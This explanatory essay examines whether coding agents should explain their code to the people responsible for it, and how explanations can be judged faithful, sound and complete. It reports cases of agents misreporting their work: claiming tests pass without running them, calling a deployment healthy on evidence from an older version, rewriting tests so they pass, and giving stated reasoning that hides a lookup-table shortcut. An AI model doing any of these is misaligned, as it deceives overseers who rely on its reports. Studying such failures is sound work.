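# Should AI agents be taught to explain code to humans, and can the explanations be checked?

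## Coding agents and the people who have to understand their code

A coding agent is an AI model that plans, edits files and runs commands by itself to finish a programming task. A person types a request in ordinary language, and minutes or hours later the agent returns changed code and a short summary of what it did. Until a few years ago, developers typed nearly all software by hand, with tools that could at most complete a line or suggest a function, but at some companies agents now write most of it.

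People approve the code that agents write, answer for it when it fails, and decide what it should do next. But agents produce code faster than these people can read it. One proposal is that the agent should also act as a tutor, explaining the code to the people responsible for it and showing them that it behaves as explained.

### What happens when an agent takes a task

An agent is a language model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads. The model then writes its next action, and the loop continues until it writes a closing message instead.

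Suppose a small online shop charges €4.90 for every delivery, and the owner asks an agent to make orders over €50 ship free. The agent starts by searching the codebase, which is all the source code of one software project, for the word "shipping". It finds a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result), reads it along with the files that use it, and adds two lines:

```
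 def shipping_cost(order):
+    if order.subtotal >= 50:
+        return 0
     return 4.90
```

The plus signs mark the new lines. A list like this, which shows the lines a change adds to and removes from a codebase, is called a diff.

Next the agent runs the shop's tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the shop's code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. One old test fails because its expected shipping charge for an €80 order is still €4.90. The agent changes that number to 0, adds a test that checks that a €20 order is still charged for shipping, and reruns all the tests, which now pass. It returns the diff with a work report, its own account of what it changed, ran and established: "Orders over €50 now ship free. All tests pass."

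The owner's request was a specification, a statement of what a program should do. Specifications can be in ordinary language, like this one, or in a formal language that a computer can process. A program's behaviour is what it returns or does for each input, whatever its author intended. Here the behaviour differs from the specification in small ways. `>=` means "greater than or equal to", so an order of exactly €50 ships free, although anyone who reads "over €50" would expect a delivery charge. If `subtotal` is the price before vouchers, a customer with €60 of goods and a €20 voucher pays €40 and still gets free delivery. The request doesn't say whether the owner wants that, no test covers it, and the agent did not mention it. The agent also did not mention that it had rewritten an old test. To find that out, the owner would have to look at the full diff or at the work record, the log of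 the agent's actions and their results.

At a company with several programmers, the change would go into a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared codebase, with the diff and a description attached. In code review, someone other than the author then reads the diff, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. This works well for two new lines, and a reviewer who knew the shop would probably ask about vouchers. It works less well for a change of three thousand lines across sixty files. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, complained in a write-up of a talk to other engineers that a typical diff is a pile of files in alphabetical order with no explanation (Litt (2026), *Understanding is the new bottleneck*).

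A reviewer often catches a colleague's mistake by thinking about the problem differently. The software engineering researcher Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that this works less well on a model's output, because a model generates the most probable continuation of a text, so even its faulty code looks plausible.

### How much of the code agents write

The highest figures come from the companies that build the models. On October 26, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before offering shares to the public. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reported from the prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.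 Claude's share was in single digits when Anthropic launched its agent Claude Code in February 2025, and had passed 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026).

Anthropic does not define a "contribution", as Montoro pointed out. If the count includes tests, configuration files and code that somebody deletes a week later, then 45 times the volume is much less than 45 times the software. But raw volume still matters for human understanding, because an engineer who could just keep up with reading their own output in 2024 would, at the same pace, now read only about 2% of it.

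Google DeepMind published a figure for human involvement. About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure. If an engineer writes three sentences of direction and an agent writes all the code, the change counts as AI-written under Anthropic's measure and as human-steered under DeepMind's. An engineer can steer in this sense without reading the code.

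Outside the AI companies, the share is lower, and the evidence is older and less reliable. In October 2025 Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers. They estimated that AI had generated or helped with 42% of their code, up from 6% for 2023, and expected the share to reach 65% by 2027, according to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it. The shares of code are developers' own estimates, and "helped with" can include code to which AI contributed little.

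More code means more pull requests to review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) described a survey, sponsored by the AI review company CodeRabbit, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of the respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. An agent's review may well catch bugs, but people learn nothing from it unless they read it.

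### Why writing code used to bring understanding with it

When programmers wrote code by hand, they had to work out how the part they were changing worked before they could change it. They learned this in the course of the work, by reading the neighbouring functions, trying changes that broke something else, and finding out why a strange-looking line was there. In the shop example, a programmer who types the condition by hand has to choose whether to compare 50 with the price before vouchers or the price after. The owner who delegates the change may never notice that there is a choice.

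The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the primary aim of programming is for programmers to build theories of how the running program solves the problem at hand, and that the program text is secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has the theory of something can do it intelligently and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can relate each part of it to the real-world matters the program helps to handle, and can say why each part is the way it is. They can also see how a requested change resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

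His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. One group had built a good compiler for a programming language, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the extensions it proposed still ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. These proposals were patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Members of the first group spotted this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. In later years, other programmers took over the compiler without that advice, and their additions buried the original structure.

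Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. This casts doubt on the hope that agents can restore understanding by writing explanations, since the second group already had good explanations from people who knew the compiler thoroughly. Unlike those documents, an agent can at least try to point out the flaws in a bad proposal, because a person can put questions and plans to it. However, Naur was generalising from a couple of cases in his own experience, and programmers do take over strangers' code and learn to work with it. His claim would be easier to defend if it said that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is very hard, rather than impossible.

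### Cognitive debt

In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied Naur's idea to agents. Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in the design or the code that make later changes slower and more expensive. In *Cognitive debt*, Storey (2026) described a similar debt in the developers' minds. Cognitive debt is the understanding that a team fails to build, or loses, by going fast, and then lacks when it has to change the program. The code may be clean, but she wrote that "the humans involved may have simply lost the plot", meaning that they may not know what the program is supposed to do, how it carries out their intentions, or how to change it.

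Storey's example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. She does not mention agents, and haste may have been enough to cause the trouble. Agents make it easier to work hastily, and they also make design decisions that a person would otherwise have had to make and might have remembered.

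Storey noted that the term was already in circulation when she took it up, but hers is the account that others point to. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called it the best explanation of the term he had seen. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines a similar term, "comprehension debt", as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. Osmani treats the two terms as interchangeable, but their emphasis differs slightly. By Osmani's definition, one well-informed engineer would be enough to keep the debt down, while Storey cares about whether the team shares its understanding and counts it as a warning sign when only one or two people know the system.

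Neither debt has an accepted measure, and Storey listed measurement among the open research questions. A program can pass every test even when its team has a heavy cognitive debt.

### A survey of the comprehension gap

The nearest thing to a number comes from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran on behalf of Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, as InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) made clear. In July and August 2026 it put questions to 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, gave the main results:

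- By the leaders' estimate, 35% of AI-generated code reaches production, the live version that customers use, before the engineering team fully understands it.
- Engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging, against 9.8 hours producing code.
- In the previous six months, 81% of the organisations had a production incident or outage that the leaders linked to AI coding tools.
- For 79%, release cycles are no faster than they were before AI.

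Undo profits when companies worry about debugging, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The answers are also managers' estimates of what their engineers do and understand. The debugging figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an agent takes over the typing, people spend fewer hours producing code, and debugging takes up a larger share of the remaining work even if it takes no longer than before. Stokel-Walker attributed the long debugging hours largely to code that teams had not fully understood. That is a reasonable guess, but a survey of opinions cannot establish it. The 35% figure also lacks a comparison. Teams shipped code they only half understood long before agents existed, so a fair test would ask the same managers about human-written code.

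Even with those caveats, the survey still supports the modest claim that leaders at companies where software failures are expensive believe a substantial part of the code goes live before their teams understand it. The CodeRabbit survey suggests the same with a different sample, although its sponsor also has a commercial interest.

Some developers already ask their agents to help them understand the agents' code. Litt, for example, has his agent write a document about each finished change, starting with the background and ending with the code. Here, an explanation means any text or other aid that tells a person what code does, how it does it or why it is written that way. Whether such explanations are worth having depends on two questions. The first is whether agents should explain their code to people at all, given that explaining takes time on both sides and agents are getting better at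 checking their own work. The second is whether anyone can check that an agent's explanation is true of the program.

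## Whether people still need to understand the code

The idea that agents should also act as tutors rests on four premises:

1. People need to understand the code that agents write.
2. They will not come to understand it unaided.
3. Explanations by the agent can supply the understanding.
4. People can check those explanations well enough to rely on them.

If the first premise is false, the other three hardly matter, because people don't need explanations of code they can safely ignore. It is also the premise that better agents could most directly undermine. This section examines it, and later sections test the others.

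### From vibe coding to a request for teaching

In a February 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, used the name "vibe coding" for programming without understanding the code. He told a model what he wanted, accepted every change without reading the diff, and pasted error messages back in until they went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow, but he thought this was not too bad for a throwaway weekend project.

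A month later Willison set a stricter standard for code that other people will depend on. He wrote that developers who put their name to code need to be confident that they understand how and why it works, ideally well enough to explain it to somebody else. He was happy for people to vibe code experiments and prototypes, but warned that they often face pressure to put a good prototype into production. He considered a model just a typing assistant, even if it wrote every line, as long as the developer had reviewed, tested and understood all of the code.

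Willison put the whole duty on the developer, but in August 2025 Xu, Feng and colleagues argued in *Position* that the tool should share it. They proposed that a coding system deliver a justification with each program, which a person who can't read code could follow and a computer could check against the program. Willison's standard is little use to such a person, who would learn nothing from reviewing the code. Their short position paper reports no experiments.

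That October, after telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work", Karpathy wrote in a post on X that he wanted them to make fewer assumptions and ask him when they were unsure. He also wanted to become a better programmer along the way, "not just get served mountains of code that I'm told works" (quoted in Coacci, 2025, *As workers fear for AI job cuts*). According to *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade* (2025), he wanted the agent to fetch the documentation for the outside software it relied on and show him that it had used the software correctly. He feared that bad code would otherwise pile up across the industry and lead to more security breaches, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* reported.

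Karpathy changed his mind about agents within weeks of this complaint, but they still lacked much of what he had asked for. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, did not ask for clarification, and did not present tradeoffs. He told anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". That list of faults is almost a year old, and newer models may well do better on every item.

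### Verifying, answering for the code, and taking part

The people who made these requests had different reasons, and better agents don't affect all of the reasons equally.

Xu and colleagues mainly wanted people to be able to verify the code. They considered human validation essential because a model can give different programs for the same request and can reproduce biases in its training data. Verification can cover many things, including whether the code matches its specification and whether its design is sound, but the result is a yes or a no, as Litt pointed out in his July 2026 talk. If something other than a person could give that answer reliably, nobody would have to understand the code to get it.

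Willison's reason was accountability. If a customer asks the shop why a €60 order with a €20 voucher shipped free last week and a €45 order did not, somebody has to give an answer and stand by it. That person can be accountable without understanding the code, as long as they can reach someone who does. The head of an airline, for example, answers for its engines without being able to repair one, but can ask somebody at the airline or the manufacturer who understands them. If an agent wrote the code and nobody read it, there may be no person who understands it. The agent can answer questions about the code, but nobody can hold the agent liable, and the responsible person still needs some way to notice when its answer is wrong.

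Litt offered a third reason, which he called understanding "to participate". A project takes many rounds with the agent, and a person's ideas for the next round come partly from what they understood in the last. Suppose the shop owner now wants a discount for regular customers. If the owner knows that the free delivery rule uses the price before vouchers, they will wonder whether the new discount should count in the same way, and perhaps whether vouchers and discounts should share one rule. Otherwise they can still ask for the discount, but the agent will settle these details. Litt argues that this reason holds even if agents verify their own work, because knowing that the code is correct doesn't help anyone decide what to build next.

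In *Understand to participate*, Willison (2026) said this way of putting it resonated with him and linked it to cognitive debt. Karpathy has described the same thing from experience, saying he was "becoming a bottleneck" in knowing what to build, why it was worth doing and how to direct his agents (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). These are the impressions of a few experienced developers who like to understand things, and none of them measured whether projects go worse without that understanding.

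The argument also has a gap. Litt shows that people who want to take part need to understand the code, but agents may come to have better ideas than people do, which would make taking part optional. Karpathy seems to expect this. In his interview with Patel, he predicted a transitional period in which people who understand a lot can stay in the loop and advance things, but said that in the long term this "probably goes away" (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*).

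Even then, some decisions would not be a matter of skill. Whether a customer with a voucher gets free delivery depends on how much the owner is willing to give away. A very good agent might predict the owner's answer, but the owner could still change their mind, and to change the rule they have to know it exists. This is a solid reason to understand what a program does, but a much weaker reason to understand how the code does it.

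### When agents check their own work

Litt concedes that agents keep getting better at verifying what they write, and he welcomes this. Some developers have already gone further. In July 2025 a new AI team at the software company StrongDM started with the rule "no hand-coded software", and by January 2026 Willison saw significant numbers of experienced developers adopting it. They have a decent case. An agent can run thousands of tests while a person reads one file, and unlike a tired reviewer, it doesn't skim the last twenty files. If its checks catch more mistakes than human reading does, a human reader mostly adds delay and false reassurance.

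Willison raised the worry that tests written by agents only help if the agents don't cheat, for example by writing a test that passes whatever the code does. Developers can catch this trick, and training may reduce it. A harder problem is that every check needs something to check against. In the shop example, all the tests passed because the agent had written or edited them to fit its own reading of the request. A second agent could notice that "over €50" and `>=` disagree by comparing them. But testing can't reveal whether vouchers should count, because neither the request nor the code contains the answer.

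A good agent would notice the gap and ask the owner about it. To understand the question, the owner has to learn that the program has two prices and that the delivery rule uses one of them. So better agents reduce the need for human understanding but don't eliminate it. People use less of that understanding to find mistakes and more of it to answer questions that only the people responsible can settle.

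### The comparison with compilers

One view is that reading an agent's code will soon seem as old-fashioned as reading the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Programmers once wrote such instructions by hand, but they moved to languages that were easier to read, and now almost nobody reads machine code. On this view, English is the next step. Karpathy says he now programs mostly in English. Xu and colleagues also compare a coding system, which translates a request into code, to a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions.

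A request to an agent is less precise than the source code given to a compiler. The definition of a programming language settles what each program means. The compiler may choose among many sequences of instructions, but each must produce the behaviour that the definition requires, so a programmer who understands the source code can predict what the compiled program will do. "Make orders over €50 ship free" has no such definition. It leaves open whether to subtract vouchers before checking the total, so two competent agents can build shops that charge the same customer different amounts.

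The randomness of language models is the smaller part of this problem, though people often blame it and Xu and colleagues mention it as well. Even if an engineer fixed the random choices so that the same request always gave the same code, the agent would still have decided about vouchers without telling anyone.

Dubach describes a mistake that did some damage. An agent had to link people's Google accounts with their accounts at the payment company Stripe, and it silently matched them by email address instead of giving each user a permanent ID. The program worked until a user had different addresses on the two accounts. Unlike a compiler error, the mistake was a bad choice about something the request had left open.

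Compilers also leave the source code in place, so a programmer changes a program by editing the source and compiling it again. Someone who works with an agent usually keeps the code and discards the conversation. The next change then starts from the code, which is the only full record of what everyone, including the agent, decided. A team could instead keep a complete and precise specification and have agents regenerate the code after every change to it. The comparison with compilers would then be quite good, and the team could probably stop reading code. It would have to understand the specification instead, which could be long for a real program.

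So the comparison doesn't show that people can skip understanding the code altogether, but it does suggest which parts they can skip. If a person has already settled what the program should do, the code that merely carries this out is similar to compiled output, and a good set of tests may be enough. The person can't safely skip the decisions that the agent made for them.

### Steering instead of reading

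Another objection is that people should understand the code but won't get there by reading it. Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, argued in *Read Less, Steer More* (March 2026) that anyone who treats an agent's output as code to read has already lost. Junior programmers he was coaching found that agents made them read far more code than before, and they asked him how to get better at it. Yang doubted that getting better at reading code was the right goal. Moving from writing code to reviewing other people's has always been hard, and good reviewers were scarce long before agents.

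He told them to interfere earlier. If they know how they want the code to look, they should make the agent write it that way, and if something makes no sense, they should make the agent justify it. An agent directed this closely is in effect typing their code for them, only faster, so reading it is like reading code they have just written themselves, which people don't usually complain about.

Yang doesn't dispute that understanding matters, since his advice is for people who want to understand the code line by line. He recommends that beginners turn off automatic acceptance of edits for a while, so that they have to read each edit as it arrives. He does challenge the assumption that people need a tutor. If they stay involved while the agent works, they may come to understand the code much as programmers did when they typed it themselves. He also tells people to make the agent justify itself,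 which is a way of asking for explanations one at a time during the work.

This method is slow because the agent can go only as fast as the person directing every edit can make decisions. Yang accepts this pace for anything new, and says that discovering things about a problem still has to go "at human speed". But nobody can direct every edit when several agents are running at once. The Decoder quotes Karpathy describing this way of working, in which people start agents, give them tasks in English, and review the results in parallel. A person then steers each task with only a few sentences, and has to know the program already to write good ones.

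Having less code would also help people keep up, and this gets too little attention. According to The Decoder, Karpathy complained that models write inefficient 1,000-line programs that they can cut to 100 lines as soon as somebody asks. In a post that Willison quoted, he also took an interest in NanoClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, partly because its core of about 4,000 lines fits in his head. Where a shorter program is possible, asking the agent for one may help people understand the code more than asking it to explain a long one.

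### An explanation can be wrong too

A fluent but false explanation makes people think they understand the code, when without it they would know they didn't. Explanations are also most likely to be false where the code is wrong, since a model that misread the request when writing the code may well repeat the misreading when describing it. Xu and colleagues sketch an example in which a server should accept only .png files as profile pictures. The code checks each file's name but saves the file even when the check fails. A model that picks up on the check but misses that the file is saved anyway may describe the code as safe, and a user who can't read code has no reason to doubt it.

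This is a serious reason to doubt that people can rely on an agent's explanations, but it doesn't remove the need to understand the code. If agents turned out to be hopeless at explaining code, people would have to find another way to understand it or accept less code.

A second description of the program can also expose a mistake that people could miss by reading only the code. If the agent says that the server rejects everything except .png files, even someone who has never read code can upload a text file and see what happens. Karpathy made a similar request when he asked the agent to show him that it had used things correctly, not just tell him. This only works for claims that are specific enough to test. If an explanation says that the server "handles uploads securely", a user has nothing specific to try, and the objection still applies.

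### Explaining only on demand

Agents are available at any hour and will answer a question about any line of code, so it may seem wasteful to teach people in advance. Nobody will ever look at most of the code again, people forget what they have learned, and some of it will be out of date before they can use it. Karpathy has moved towards this view. The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy* quotes him as saying, "You shouldn't write documentation for people anymore". He would write it for agents, and an agent that understands a piece of software can then explain it to any human.

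For details, asking an agent seems to be enough. Few developers learned a manual by heart, and an agent that answers questions is better than a manual. But people have to know what to ask. The shop owner could have got a correct answer about vouchers at any time, but didn't know there was anything to ask.

In Naur's compiler story, the second group could get personal advice from the people who had built the compiler, but it still proposed extensions that ignored what the compiler could already do. The first group, which had built the compiler, saw the problems as soon as it looked at the proposals. An agent that reviews people's plans might do the same without teaching them anything beforehand. The story is therefore stronger evidence against relying on an agent that waits for questions than against relying on one that speaks up when it sees a bad plan.

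It is harder to recover later why code was written a certain way than what it does. While an agent works on a task, it can read the request, the results of its commands and the approaches that failed. A new session a year later starts from the code and whatever the team saved, and if nobody saved the reasons, the agent has to guess them. Somebody therefore has to ask for the reasons during the work, or arrange for the agent to write them down unprompted.

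Litt also argues that people think of the next step using concepts they already have, and they can't look up a concept they don't know they are missing. So the program's main ideas and the decisions the agent made on somebody's behalf are worth teaching in advance. In the shop example, that would be a sentence or two about vouchers. Most of the rest can wait until somebody asks.

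## What makes an explanation of code faithful

Suppose a library asks an agent to charge for books that come back late, and the agent writes this function:

```
def late_fee(days):
    if days <= 0:
        return 0
    return min(2 * days, 20)
```

`min` returns the smaller of its two numbers, so the fee is 6 dollars for a book three days late and 20 dollars for one three weeks late. The agent then writes to the librarian: "It charges two dollars a day. I ran it for 1, 3 and 7 days and got 2, 6 and 14 dollars. I kept the rule simple so that staff can work out a fee in their heads."

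Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Running the function with an input of 12 days shows that the description of the rate is wrong, because the fee is 20 dollars instead of 24. The account of the trial runs is still accurate if the agent's work record contains them. Neither the program nor a log of commands can show whether the agent had the staff in mind.

### The program, the record and the reasoning

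An explanation is faithful if it matches the thing it describes, so anyone checking it has to know what that thing is. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers using a coding agent, separates the developers' explanations of how they worked from their explanations of the code they submitted, because a general account of how a feature should work may not fit the code that a person actually produced. An agent's explanation can be faithful to any of these:

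- **The program.** The explanation matches the program's behaviour.
- **The record.** The work record supports what the agent claims about its work.
- **The reasoning.** The reason that the agent states did influence what it wrote.

An explanation is faithful to the record if the record contains evidence for its claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, accept a claim only if the record supports its scope, its conditions and the state of the software it refers to. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live system as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the record was for an older version. They also note that missing support does not prove a claim false. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them is unfaithful to the record even if the tests would have passed.

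An agent can state its real reason for a change even when that reason rests on a mistake about the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes an agent that claimed in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer, that some existing code handled every email field of a certain kind. The code handled only the first two, and the agent submitted a wrong patch because it believed the claim.

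An explanation can also describe a method that works but that the model didn't use. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the 1. That method gives 95, but inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. In a coding example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small model often passed the visible tests with a lookup table while its stated reasoning contained only generic debugging.

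Xu and colleagues want coding systems to deliver a justification with each program, and they ask that it have two properties. The first, cognitive alignment, means that the justification is in natural language and follows the way people reason, so that a non-expert can judge the system's decisions without reading code. The second, semantic faithfulness, means that the justification accurately reflects the system's internal process and is consistent with what the program does, in a way that a computer can check. Semantic faithfulness therefore includes both faithfulness to the reasoning and faithfulness to the program.

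Xu and colleagues' picture-upload example is a good argument for checking separately whether an explanation describes the code correctly and whether it gives the model's real reason. In their sketch, the model notices the .png check but misses that the code saves the file anyway. Suppose it wrote "this is safe because the code checks the file type". It would be giving its real reason and a false description of the program. A verdict of "not semantically faithful" would be right, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the model had misread the code or made up its reason.

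A program's behaviour usually matters most to the people responsible for it, since it affects customers whatever the agent was thinking. Behaviour is also the easiest of the three to check from outside, because anyone can run the program.

### Sound and complete explanations

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, its behaviour is a set of input-output pairs. For delays of 0 to 14 days, `late_fee` produces 15 pairs, including (0, 0), (9, 18) and (14, 20). An explanation also picks out a set of pairs that could occur if it were true. The explanation "Never more than 20" allows (3, 6), which the program produces, and (3, 17), which it doesn't. It rules out (12, 24).

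Write *P* for the set of pairs that the program produces and *E* for the set that the explanation allows. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, define two properties of formal specifications in this way, and the definitions carry over to explanations in ordinary language:

- An explanation is sound if *P* ⊆ *E*, which means that it allows every pair the program produces.
- An explanation is complete if *E* ⊆ *P*, which means that it allows no other pairs.

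An explanation that is both sound and complete describes the program's behaviour exactly, so *E* = *P*. If an explanation is unsound, the program contradicts it on at least one input, and running the program on that input is enough to refute it. A sound but incomplete explanation never contradicts the program, but it allows behaviour that the program doesn't have.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. The explanation "It returns something" is sound for almost any function. Huang and colleagues give the formal counterpart, the specification `ensures true`, which every program satisfies and from which the reader learns nothing. An explanation that contradicts itself is trivially complete because it allows no input-output pairs.

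Some papers use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if everything it allows is correct, and complete if it excludes nothing that is correct. One example is a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. A model's specification for it fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allows [9]. *VerusEval* calls this specification complete but unsound, while by Huang and colleagues' definitions it is sound but incomplete. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verifiable code, also uses "unsound" for a condition that accepts incorrect outputs. Both usages are reasonable, since Huang and colleagues ask whether the specification is true of the program, while Wang and colleagues ask whether every output that meets the specification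 is correct. From here on, "sound" means true of the program.

### Four grades of explanation

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, used comments of different quality in an experiment with programmers. Each comment described an assertion, a condition in the code that raises an error when it is false. They graded a comment as exact if it was equivalent to the assertion, under-specified if it was less strict, over-specified if stricter, and incorrect if stricter in some cases and less strict in others. The same grades work for an explanation of a program, with the program's pairs in place of the assertion.

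Here are four explanations of `late_fee` for delays of 0 to 14 days, assuming that fees are whole dollars and never negative:

| Explanation | Program's 15 pairs that it allows | Other pairs that it allows | Sound | Complete | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two dollars a day, at most 20" | 15 | 0 | yes | yes | exact |
| "Never more than 20" | 15 | 300 | yes | no | under-specified |
| "Two dollars a day, at most 20, and always under 20" | 10 | 0 | no | yes | over-specified |
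| "Two dollars a day" | 11 | 4 | no | no | incorrect |

The over-specified explanation fails on days 10 to 14. The rule gives a fee of 20 dollars there, but the added clause forbids it, so no fee satisfies both. An over-specified explanation states a guarantee that the program doesn't meet. "Two dollars a day" is right through day 10 but wrong on the other 4 of the 15 inputs, where it gives 22, 24, 26 and 28 dollars instead of 20.

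The grades show what kind of mistake an explanation contains, but not how bad it is. "Three dollars a day" would also count as incorrect, although it is wrong on 14 inputs instead of 4. "It returns a number" and "never more than 20" would both count as under-specified, although the librarian at least learns from the second that there is a limit. Assessing how bad a mistake is takes a count of the affected inputs, or some judgement about which inputs matter.

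Exact explanations are realistic for a four-line function but mostly not for a whole program, because an explanation that settled every case would tend to be about as long as the code. Wang and colleagues note that in practice even formal specifications are always more abstract than the programs that satisfy them, and so allow more behaviours. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) similarly argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations of a model's decisions lose information by definition, so researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is strictly faithful. For code, it seems reasonable to insist on soundness and to ask for as much completeness as the reader's task requires.

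### Plausible, useful and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. "Two dollars a day" is very plausible because it is short, it fits most of the fees a librarian will see, and a reader who glances at the code will find `2 * days` there.

They were writing about faithfulness to a model's reasoning and concluded that human judgement should play no part in measuring it. People can't compare an explanation with reasoning they can't see, so their ratings measure only plausibility. This objection is weaker for explanations of code, because a person can run the program with 12 days as the input and compare the fee with the explanation. It still fully applies to anyone who finds an explanation clear and rates it as accurate without running or reading the code.

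*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate dimension alongside the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights don't show how the system reached its answer, but they help users, who find the content words more convincing and so accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. An explanation can also be faithful but of little use. A table of all 15 fees is exact, but a librarian who wants to know the rule would rather have one sentence.

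An explanation can be faithful even when the code is wrong. If the library had wanted a limit of 10 dollars, "two dollars a day, at most 20" would still describe the program exactly, and it would show the librarian the mistake. Models sometimes describe what the code was apparently meant to do rather than what it does. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) took a function that returns the first element of a list, which is always the smallest, and changed it to return the last. GPT-4 still wrote that it "returns the smallest element in the heap". In another of their examples, a sorting function cut a list at a third of its length instead of the middle, and the model described the actual cut and pointed out that it was a mistake.

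Faithful descriptions of faulty code could expose many bugs. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined 191 bugs in code by a DeepSeek model and 203 in code by Claude Opus. A reader could recognise the wrong behaviour from a description in ordinary language for 156 of the DeepSeek bugs and 169 of the Claude bugs, more than 80% in each case. These are counts of bugs that a description could reveal, and real readers may notice fewer.

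Correct code can also come with a bad explanation. An agent may fix a bug but misunderstand its cause, and the working fix then makes the wrong diagnosis more believable. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) states that "repair success does not certify its explanation".

### Speed, security and purpose

Two functions can produce the same pairs even if one takes a millisecond and the other an hour, so claims about speed fall outside the definition. Some researchers exclude them on purpose. For example, *AuXSpec* (2026) instructs the judge of whether a specification is sound and complete to leave resource bounds out of the report. Treating speed as a separate claim and measuring it is simpler than counting running time as part of the output.

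Fluent writing is no guide to whether such a claim is true. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tested explanations by GPT-2, a small and very old model. The explanations were fluent, but only about 18% gave the right time complexity, meaning how the running time grows with the size of the input. Guessing among the three possible answers would have scored 33%. Current models are far better than GPT-2, so the 18% figure is of little interest now.

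Some security claims fit the definition well, such as the claim that a server rejects everything except .png files. The difficulty is finding the input that breaks the claim before an attacker does. Other claims don't fit, such as the claim that no customer can learn anything about another customer's orders. No single pair of input and output can show whether this is true, so a tester has to compare two runs that differ only in the other customer's data. The pairs also leave out timing, which leaks information if the shop takes slightly longer to answer when an order exists.

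Running the code cannot confirm a statement of purpose. Suppose the agent writes that the limit in `late_fee` is there "so that a forgotten book never costs more than it is worth". The librarian who asked for the limit would know whether that was the purpose, or the original request might contain the reason. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (Murphy et al., 2026) proposes that an agent split its case for a program into smaller claims and leave some of them as conjectures for a person to verify. One of its examples is the claim that a program's way of sorting risks into tiers follows best practice in the field.

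A reader can still use the program to check whether it fails to serve the stated purpose. If the purpose is to keep the fee below the price of the book, a limit of 20 dollars fails for a paperback that costs 8. An agent makes this mismatch easy to spot when it writes "the fee stops at 20 dollars" and gives the purpose in a separate sentence.

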